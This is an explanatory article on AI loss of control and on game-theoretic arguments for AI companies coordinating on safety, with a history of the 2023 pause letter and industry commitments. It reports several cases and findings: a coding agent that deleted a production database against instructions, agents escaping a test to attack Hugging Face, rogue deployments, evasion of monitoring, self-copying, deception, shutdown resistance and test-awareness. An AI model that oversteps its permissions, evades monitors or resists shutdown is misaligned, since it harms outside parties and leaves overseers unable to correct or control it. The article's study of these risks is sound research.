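# Loss of control over generative AI as a reason for AI companies to coordinate on safety

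## What loss of control means and why it prompts calls for joint action

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Companies that build the most capable systems have raised this possibility themselves, and have argued that no company can prevent it by slowing down alone, because its competitors would carry on. The concern has therefore become a reason for rival firms to act together, by sharing what they know or agreeing on how fast to develop the technology. How good a reason it is depends partly on what people mean by loss of control, which varies.

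Generative AI is software that learns from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. A chatbot returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent uses the same kind of model but gives it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and a task to carry out over many steps. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and feeds back the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends or something interrupts it. Because the software executes these commands, an agent's mistake can delete a file rather than just produce a wrong sentence.

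Agents can also now work for longer without help. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that the length of tasks agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 they reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

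Frontier companies build models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and there are few of them. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opened their internal models to outside assessors for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for the most advanced models assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 providers.

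### Three working definitions

Bengio and colleagues define loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control "and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead defined them as having "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers cases in which people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly. The ordinary misbehaviour of present systems meets neither definition.

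The EU's definition is much wider. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain control. The chapter is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. On their reading, this counts as loss of control under the Code because the user could not reliably direct the system. It does not count under the wording of the 2025 international report, because people regained control easily.

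*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way this can happen is by a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days, though the law's list of definitions does not include the phrase "loss of control". Even if no one is harmed, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

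The same event can therefore count as a loss of control in the EU, as a reportable incident in California only if someone is hurt, and not as a loss of control to the international panel. Stix and colleagues proposed a scale to deal with these differences. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as an example. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

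The scale is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. In 130 works, the review found only 12 passages that described a scenario concretely enough to estimate its cost in dollars. It used that same estimate to measure both how severe an event was and how hard it was to interrupt, so its chart cannot really separate the two. The distinction between kinds of loss of control still matters for coordination. A company has its own commercial reasons to stop its agents from deleting customers' databases, so the case for rivals acting together rests mainly on the bounded and strict kinds.

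### Sudden and gradual loss

In a sudden loss of control, which researchers usually call active, a system resists or evades oversight by concealing what it is doing, disabling monitoring, or copying itself somewhere its developer cannot reach. A gradual loss, which they call passive, can happen without any system disobeying. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how competitive pressure and trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to check, until eventually people can no longer meaningfully intervene.

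The two pairs of terms do not match perfectly, since a system could also undermine its monitors gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judged gradual emergence more likely than an instantaneous break. Direct evidence for the gradual route is so far small in scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI assistance. They call it highly speculative to extrapolate from findings like this to a society that cannot regain control of its decisions, which seems fair.

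Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with less and less human involvement, could connect the two routes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms it might take. Agents might improve the algorithms they run on and so become better at improving algorithms, or they might generate training data, learn from it, and then generate better data. Competition would push companies to hand over most of their research to AI, and staff would understand less and less of how each new model was made. This gradual loss of control inside the company would leave few people able to spot a sudden one. Clymer and colleagues were highly uncertain whether such loops would produce rapid gains.

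### Misuse and concentration of power

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person controls the model and uses it to do harm, for example by writing malicious software. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify loss of control under malfunctions rather than malicious use, and the EU's Code lists it separately from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The two problems can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, which nobody would then control.

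Concentration of power is also distinct from loss of control. The systems obey a small group of people, who gain an unhealthy advantage over everyone else. The European Commission names it as a separate example of risk. The distinction matters because remedies for one can worsen the other. Clymer and colleagues favour strong security to keep powerful systems from spreading, but acknowledge that wider spread might reduce the concentration of power. An agreement among the leading companies raises the same difficulty, since it could concentrate power in their hands.

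### Five conditions for a serious loss

Bengio and colleagues write that a loss-of-control scenario would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that provides the opportunity. They also discuss whether anyone detects the behaviour and whether anyone can end it. It is clearer to count these separately, which gives five conditions: the system is capable enough, it pursues something unintended, it has access to real systems, nobody notices in time, and nobody can stop it.

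Capability is a matter of degree. The relevant skills include long-term planning, deception and self-replication, and experts disagree on which combination would be enough for a loss of control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems had only rudimentary forms of these skills. Models could not, for example, reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training. Misalignment is also a matter of degree, because it varies in how often it appears and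 how persistently a system pursues the wrong goal.

It is also the condition for which the evidence is hardest to interpret. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control, including strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and autonomous replication, in models available up to mid-2025. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which they stress is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of replication had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so better evidence may never arrive in the usual way.

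A misaligned system does not by itself mean loss of control, because good enough safeguards might contain it. The system's access also matters, and companies can adjust it more directly than the other conditions. An agent with cloud accounts and permission to run code has many more ways to cause harm than a customer-service chatbot. Restricting an agent's access makes it safer but also less useful.

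In any single incident, either someone notices the problem while it can still be fixed or nobody does. The chance of noticing in time can be higher or lower, and testing before release has become a weaker safeguard because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests.

Stopping an AI system can be difficult to varying degrees, or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) centres on the distinction between cases where stopping the system is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". It cautions that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, because people might survive but be permanently marginalised.

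METR assessed whether, in early 2026, AI agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Of the five conditions, the first four were therefore plausibly within reach on a small scale, but the last was not. METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Later that year, the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke out of a test and attacked outside systems, drew attention to the same problem.

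Bengio and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how dangerous a model must be before it requires safeguards. Because so many of these judgments are matters of degree, each company will tend to set its own threshold, and commercial pressure will tend to shift it.

### Why one company's caution may not be enough

The basic argument for joint action is economic. A serious loss of control would harm everyone, including people who never used the product, so the company responsible would bear only a small part of the harm. But a company that takes precautions bears the burden of them itself. Bengio and colleagues give the standard example of a firm that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. If the competitor then releases a similar system anyway, the delay has done little to make the world safer. Every company might therefore press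 on even if each would prefer that all of them slow down. Researchers have studied this situation with formal models of a race. Governments that treat AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice.

Each step of this argument is open to dispute. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, in which case coordination would burden companies for no benefit. Caution does not always cost money, because customers pay for reliable products, and a company with a long lead could wait without falling behind. The argument also does not show that the companies should be the ones to coordinate. Law is the usual remedy when private firms harm outsiders, and a government can bind a reluctant firm in a way that its rivals cannot.

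Coordination can be divided into four levels. The mildest is for companies to share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and ways of testing for them. Signatories of the EU's Code already recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods. Sharing information mostly helps people notice a problem in time, but it requires companies to give up some trade secrets.

Common standards go further, with companies adopting the same safeguards and the same capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability that trigger a safeguard, a review or a halt. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate industry-consensus practices, but each developer sets its own thresholds.

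Checking one another means finding out, directly or through an outside assessor, whether a rival does what it has promised. METR's pilot exercise is an early version, and METR wants such assessments done periodically throughout the industry. METR also disclosed the pilot's limits. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and companies could redact such information about themselves.

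Agreed limits on pace are the most demanding level. Companies might slow their gains in capability so that safety work can keep up (pacing), or stop some training, testing or releases for a time (a pause). This is the only level that acts directly on how capable systems become. It also gives companies the most to gain from cheating, because a company that kept to a limit while a rival secretly broke it would lose ground and gain little safety. Such an agreement therefore needs a shared measure of capability to define the limit, and a way for companies to check that the others respect it.

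## Before 2023: why rivals who fear the same disaster may still race

People worried that competition would make AI developers careless before any of today's chatbots existed. Much of the early work on this problem used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory models leave out most of what goes on inside a company, but researchers can use them to work out when developers who all fear the same disaster will race anyway, and what would have to change for them to stop.

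### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the risk of disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

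A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams all know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake by choosing just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 whenever the leader succeeds, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So it overtakes, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay in front. The pressure stops once the leader's safety falls to 0.4, because the second team would then have to go just below 0.2 to win, and it can expect 0.2 by letting the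 leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

More generally, if the leader's safety is s and its lead is Δ, overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the other team and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example this leaves a 60% chance of disaster, although neither team wants one. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe without giving the other team a reason to overtake.

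The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. With enmity at 0.5 and the maximum capability at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk of disaster because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. Each of five teams is less likely to win than each of two, so each gives up less by cutting corners. Information about the teams' strength also raises the risk. A team that doesn't know how strong any team is, including itself, can't tell whether it needs to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to drop some of its precautions.

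Extra teams can, however, lower the risk slightly when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With the maximum capability at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. Knowing everyone's capability can also be riskier than knowing only one's own. With enmity at 1 and the maximum capability at 2, two teams face a 42% risk if each knows both capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own.

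Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, though merging would put more power in fewer hands. Their finding about information also complicates the case for more openness between companies, but it concerns knowledge of rivals' strength in a single race where nobody can make a promise. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise is treated differently in models with repeated choices.

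### A two-company example

Trust is easier to see in a smaller game. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each earns 4. If one races while the other pauses, the racer earns 6 and the other nothing. If both race, each earns 3. Racing is also dangerous, so each company that races costs both of them an expected loss of x. A company's payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
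|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | −x |
| Company races | 6 − x | 3 − 2x |

If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice when 6 − x is more than 4, that is, when x is below 2. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 3 − 2x is more than −x, that is, when x is below 3.

When x is below 2, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If x is 1, for example, both companies race and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 4 each by pausing. This happens even if both fully understand the danger.

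Between 2 and 3, a company prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. At 2.5, pausing alongside a rival earns 4, against 3.5 for racing, but pausing while the rival races loses 2.5, against 2 for racing too. Both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above 3, a company does better by pausing whatever its rival does. At 4, a company facing a racing rival loses 4 by pausing and 5 by racing.

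In this game, x includes only the company's own share of the harm, so it could stay below 2 even if the danger to everyone else were enormous. Convincing executives that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough unless something also makes them bear more of the harm.

### What makes restraint more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked through the same kind of table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). By cooperation they meant that each company maintains an acceptable investment in safety on the understanding that others will too. They expected the companies to keep competing over products.

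They identified five conditions that favour cooperation. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they are confident that others will (high trust), if each gains a lot from mutual cooperation (shared upside), and if all do badly when nobody cooperates (shared downside). It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't (low exposure) and gains little by not cooperating when others do (low advantage).

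If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it should pause when its expected payoff from pausing is higher than its expected payoff from racing. With the numbers above, it should pause when p > 3 − x. The company therefore needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will pause if x is 2.2, and more than 20% confident if x is 2.8.

Raising x makes racing less attractive, but it also hurts a company that pauses alone, so exposure gets worse. The overall effect still favours pausing, because joining a race doubles the loss. A fine on racing discourages racing without worsening exposure. With x at 1, where the companies would otherwise race, a fine of 1.5 on every company that races would lead each to pause if it were more than 50% confident that the other would too.

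Askell and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers penalise them for failures. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions. They also concede that being first may be worth less in AI than people assume, which would weaken the incentive to race.

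OpenAI had already tried to reduce the pressure to race. In its 2018 Charter, it said it worried about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

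In the 2013 model, such a promise amounts to having almost no enmity towards the leader, which lets the leader be as careful as it likes. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI. The promise did not cover a careless rival, the case in which a race is most dangerous, and it bound no other company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles leave the promise out, though the Charter still contains it.

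### When self-interest favours a pause

In the 2013 model a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that limit. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven. Two work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Their preprint concerns two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and it has four parameters:

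- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is relative to the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) stands for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, it makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

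A state that pauses runs no risk of disaster. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Roussel and colleagues derive that figure from surveys of AI researchers. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the parameters. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, so the result depends on each side's confidence in the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

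For two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. So a joint pause can hold once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but the disaster has to be nearly nine times as bad before each state would pause whatever the other did. These are the same three ranges as in the two-company game. The boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W falls to 0.7, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if σ rises to 0.2 instead.

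Subversion has no counterpart in the two-company game, because it requires one side to be clearly ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard chooses to race, while the frontrunner still prefers to pause. A leading AI company that slowed down alone could end up in the frontrunner's position.

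The model makes a pause look easier than it would be, for two reasons. It assumes that states that both pause still end up with a safe superintelligence and a winner, so they lose nothing by waiting. It also assumes a 15% risk. At 5%, the boundary between Preemption and Trust for equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.9, although Safe Harmony then begins at 5.2 rather than 8.9 because racers also gain less speed.

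Roussel and colleagues conclude that the conditions for a self-interested pause may be closer than people assume, citing polls, expert statements and new government institutes since 2023. This evidence suggests that governments perceive a higher C than before, but it doesn't show how high, so nobody can tell from it which of the four outcomes applies.

A company that comes second usually keeps some of its customers, so W is probably lower for companies than for rival states, which favours restraint. But a company that counts only its own losses will also have a lower C, which favours racing.

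### Repeated choices, different beliefs and mistaken leads

All these models describe a single decision. But companies release AI models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose the two companies in the example play repeatedly with x at 1, and each agrees to pause until the other races, then race forever. A company that breaks the agreement gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, and then 1 instead of 4 in every later one. Neither company gains by breaking the agreement if both value each round at least a quarter as much as the one before it, so repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

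Cooperation is harder to sustain if cheating is hard to see. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, each round has to be worth at least half as much as the one before. If it takes three, each has to be worth at least about 63% as much. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same in a more elaborate model, where two firms continuously choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing (not getting ahead of safety research) are, and at high risk only pacing is. If firms' internal models stay hidden for a while before release, pacing at intermediate risk is stable only when the delay is short enough.

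More information about rivals did harm in the 2013 model, but it helps here because these firms can react to what they see. Even a small gain can be enough to make a firm race. In the example of a leader whose rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. It therefore races for a gain of less than 2%, although both firms would earn more if both slowed down.

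Repetition also encourages cooperation only if there will be a next round. If AI systems began improving themselves quickly, one company might gain a lead that its rivals could not close, and the threat of later retaliation would do little to restrain it. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-off game. Cooperation would then be hardest to maintain when loss of control was most likely.

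Companies also disagree about the danger. Suppose one company puts x at 2.5 and would pause if it trusted its rival, while the rival puts x at 1. In a single round, the rival will race whatever the cautious company does, and if the cautious company knows this, it will race too. If the cautious company puts x at 3.5, it will pause alone, fall behind, and still face the risk its rival creates. A group of companies will tend to move at the pace of the one that worries least. Askell and colleagues add that a company might underinvest in safety without meaning to, and that an unclear agreement leaves rivals unsure whether anyone has broken it.

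Mistakes about the lead have less predictable effects. In the earlier case from Armstrong and colleagues, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it lowers its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If it thinks it is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. Roussel and colleagues likewise conjecture that more doubt about who leads would leave more room for a pause, but they have not worked this out.

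The experimental evidence is less encouraging. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where unsafe choices brought faster progress, higher immediate payoffs and a growing risk. Participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less often when they were ahead. Both factors mattered more than participants' attitudes to risk. The players were individuals rather than firms, and each risked only their own payoff, so the experiment is better evidence about the psychology of racing than about rivals who face a shared disaster. If companies behave similarly, one that is ahead but believes it is behind could take risks to catch up.

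### Whether talk of a race can start one

Because beliefs about rivals matter so much in these models, talk about rivals might matter too. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated the story of an AI race as a risk separate from those of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that the perception of a race, more than falling behind, would lead countries to rush out unsafe systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race.

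The two-company game helps show when this could be true. With x at 2.5, a company pauses if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will pause. If speeches and lobbying lower its confidence from 60% to 40%, it starts to race, and its rival then has good reason to do the same, even though the technology and the profits haven't changed. With x below 2, the companies would have raced without the talk, and with x above 3, no talk about the rival's intentions would make them race. Talk could still do harm in those cases by persuading people that coming second would be ruinous.

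There is some evidence that claims about China racing to build AGI have been exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China's policy focused mainly on spreading AI through the economy, and that the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used China as a justification.

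These accounts are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and *Against racing to AGI* also relies on his work. China's government and its companies may also want different things. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. An agreement among a handful of firms under one government would cover much of the problem if the American companies are indeed racing mainly against each other, but otherwise it would leave out important rivals.

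## 2023: public warnings and the first plan for pausing together

Before 2023, mostly researchers worried that competing AI developers would neglect safety. That changed in March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a more advanced successor to the model behind ChatGPT, while Microsoft and Google were rushing out rival products. Over the next six months, people who shared the worry produced an open letter, a one-sentence warning and a set of promises to the US government. None of these settled what a company should do if one of its models turned out to be dangerous. At the end of September, two researchers published a plan for that case.

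### The call for a six-month pause

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models, and the institute said that point had come.

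The letter is vague about control. It mentions an "out-of-control race" between labs, systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and "loss of control of our civilization". The second of these phrases comes closest to the EU's later definition of loss of control. The letter does not describe how a system might escape its developers, and it raises the danger alongside propaganda and job losses.

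Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so people to sign, and more than 31,000 eventually did. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Some early signatures were false because people maliciously added names before the institute tightened its checks, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

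No company paused. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, and by October Gizmodo (2023) described the supposed pause as "more like a firing gun". Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told the Guardian, in an interview that Globeistan reposted as *AI-focused tech firms locked in 'race to the bottom', warns MIT professor*, that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". This is much the same explanation as one based on the race models.

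The institute had hoped that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve this pressure, but its letter gave each company little reason to believe that the others would keep it. The institute suggested a limit on the computing power used in training, but there was no agreed definition of "more powerful than GPT-4", and nobody had the job of checking. In the two-company game, the letter may have made each company slightly more confident that its rival would pause, but it didn't change the rewards of racing. The limit was also set at the level of OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI would have had to stop advancing while its rivals caught up.

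Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given a different explanation, that a pause would have been pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down now but wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, so studying misalignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in these ways, so researchers could put another year or two to good use.

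Amodei's point is fair for laboratory research but weaker as a reply to the whole letter, because the institute wanted the time for writing shared rules and setting up regulators, and neither task needed a more capable model. In the same essay, he still asked companies to agree on common safety standards. Anthropic was also one of the companies that a pause would have constrained. His remark concerns only the call for a pause, and he signed the extinction statement two months after the letter.

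Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. By then Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, hoped instead that a summit the British government was organising would help slow AI down. He pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can delay releases if they want to.

### The extinction statement and the White House commitments

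On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, executives from Microsoft, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign.

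The sentence does not mention control. Extinction could come from a system that nobody can stop, or from people who use an obedient system to design a disease, and the signatories did not have to agree on which, or on a remedy. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. The brevity probably also explains why the heads of three leading companies could sign, though none of them had paused two months earlier. The letter had asked them to stop training models, whereas signing the statement did not put them at a competitive disadvantage.

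In July, seven companies made more practical promises at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out their eight commitments in full. The companies agreed to test for problems of control, among other things, by examining whether models could use tools, control physical systems or make copies of themselves. They also agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards through a common forum. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, the same month.

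But the companies did not say what test result would be too dangerous, and they did not promise to stop if a model proved able to copy itself. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. Fortune (2023) noted in July that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations, and Aguirre told Axios they were "not nearly up to the task". In September the White House announced that eight more companies had joined (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies had agreed to share information and develop common standards, but not to check on one another or to limit the pace of development.

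### Speculative, distracting or promotional?

Many sceptics pointed to the gap between what models could do in 2023 and what the signatories feared. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) described the letter's more catastrophic risks as "out of the realms of science fiction". The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, still took this view in June 2026. Its *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) noted that three years after the letter "humans are still around" and unemployment was only 4.3%.

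Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against the letter, which mainly warned about GPT-4's successors. The Future of Life Institute also conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the implications would be profound if it was right. Tests from the time are stronger evidence for the sceptics. ARC Evals, now called METR, examined versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release and concluded that they did not have dangerous capabilities. Companies then kept building new models during the six months when the institute had wanted them to stop, and no catastrophe followed. In hindsight, the letter seems to have come too early.

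The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 changed part of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it is no longer speculative that agents can get past their developers' controls and attack outsiders. The claim that they could cause human extinction is still speculative. Amodei himself wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His larger fear, that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, is a forecast.

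Others objected that the warnings drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The institute had cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors in support of its letter. The four responded within days that the real harms came from companies deploying AI now, and that the letter fed the hype. The institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported work on present harms, including the EU's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also said the world needed to deal with both.

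The warnings did not obviously draw attention away from present harms in 2023. That September, Axios reported that discussion around the world had focused intensely on social, political and economic risks, and the companies' White House commitments covered bias, privacy and AI-generated images as well as self-replication. Present harms might still have received more attention without the warnings. Since 2026 it has been harder to argue that rogue agents are a distraction from present harms, because they have already harmed Hugging Face. The objection still has force as a point about priorities, because slowing gains in capability does nothing for people whom existing systems already treat unfairly.

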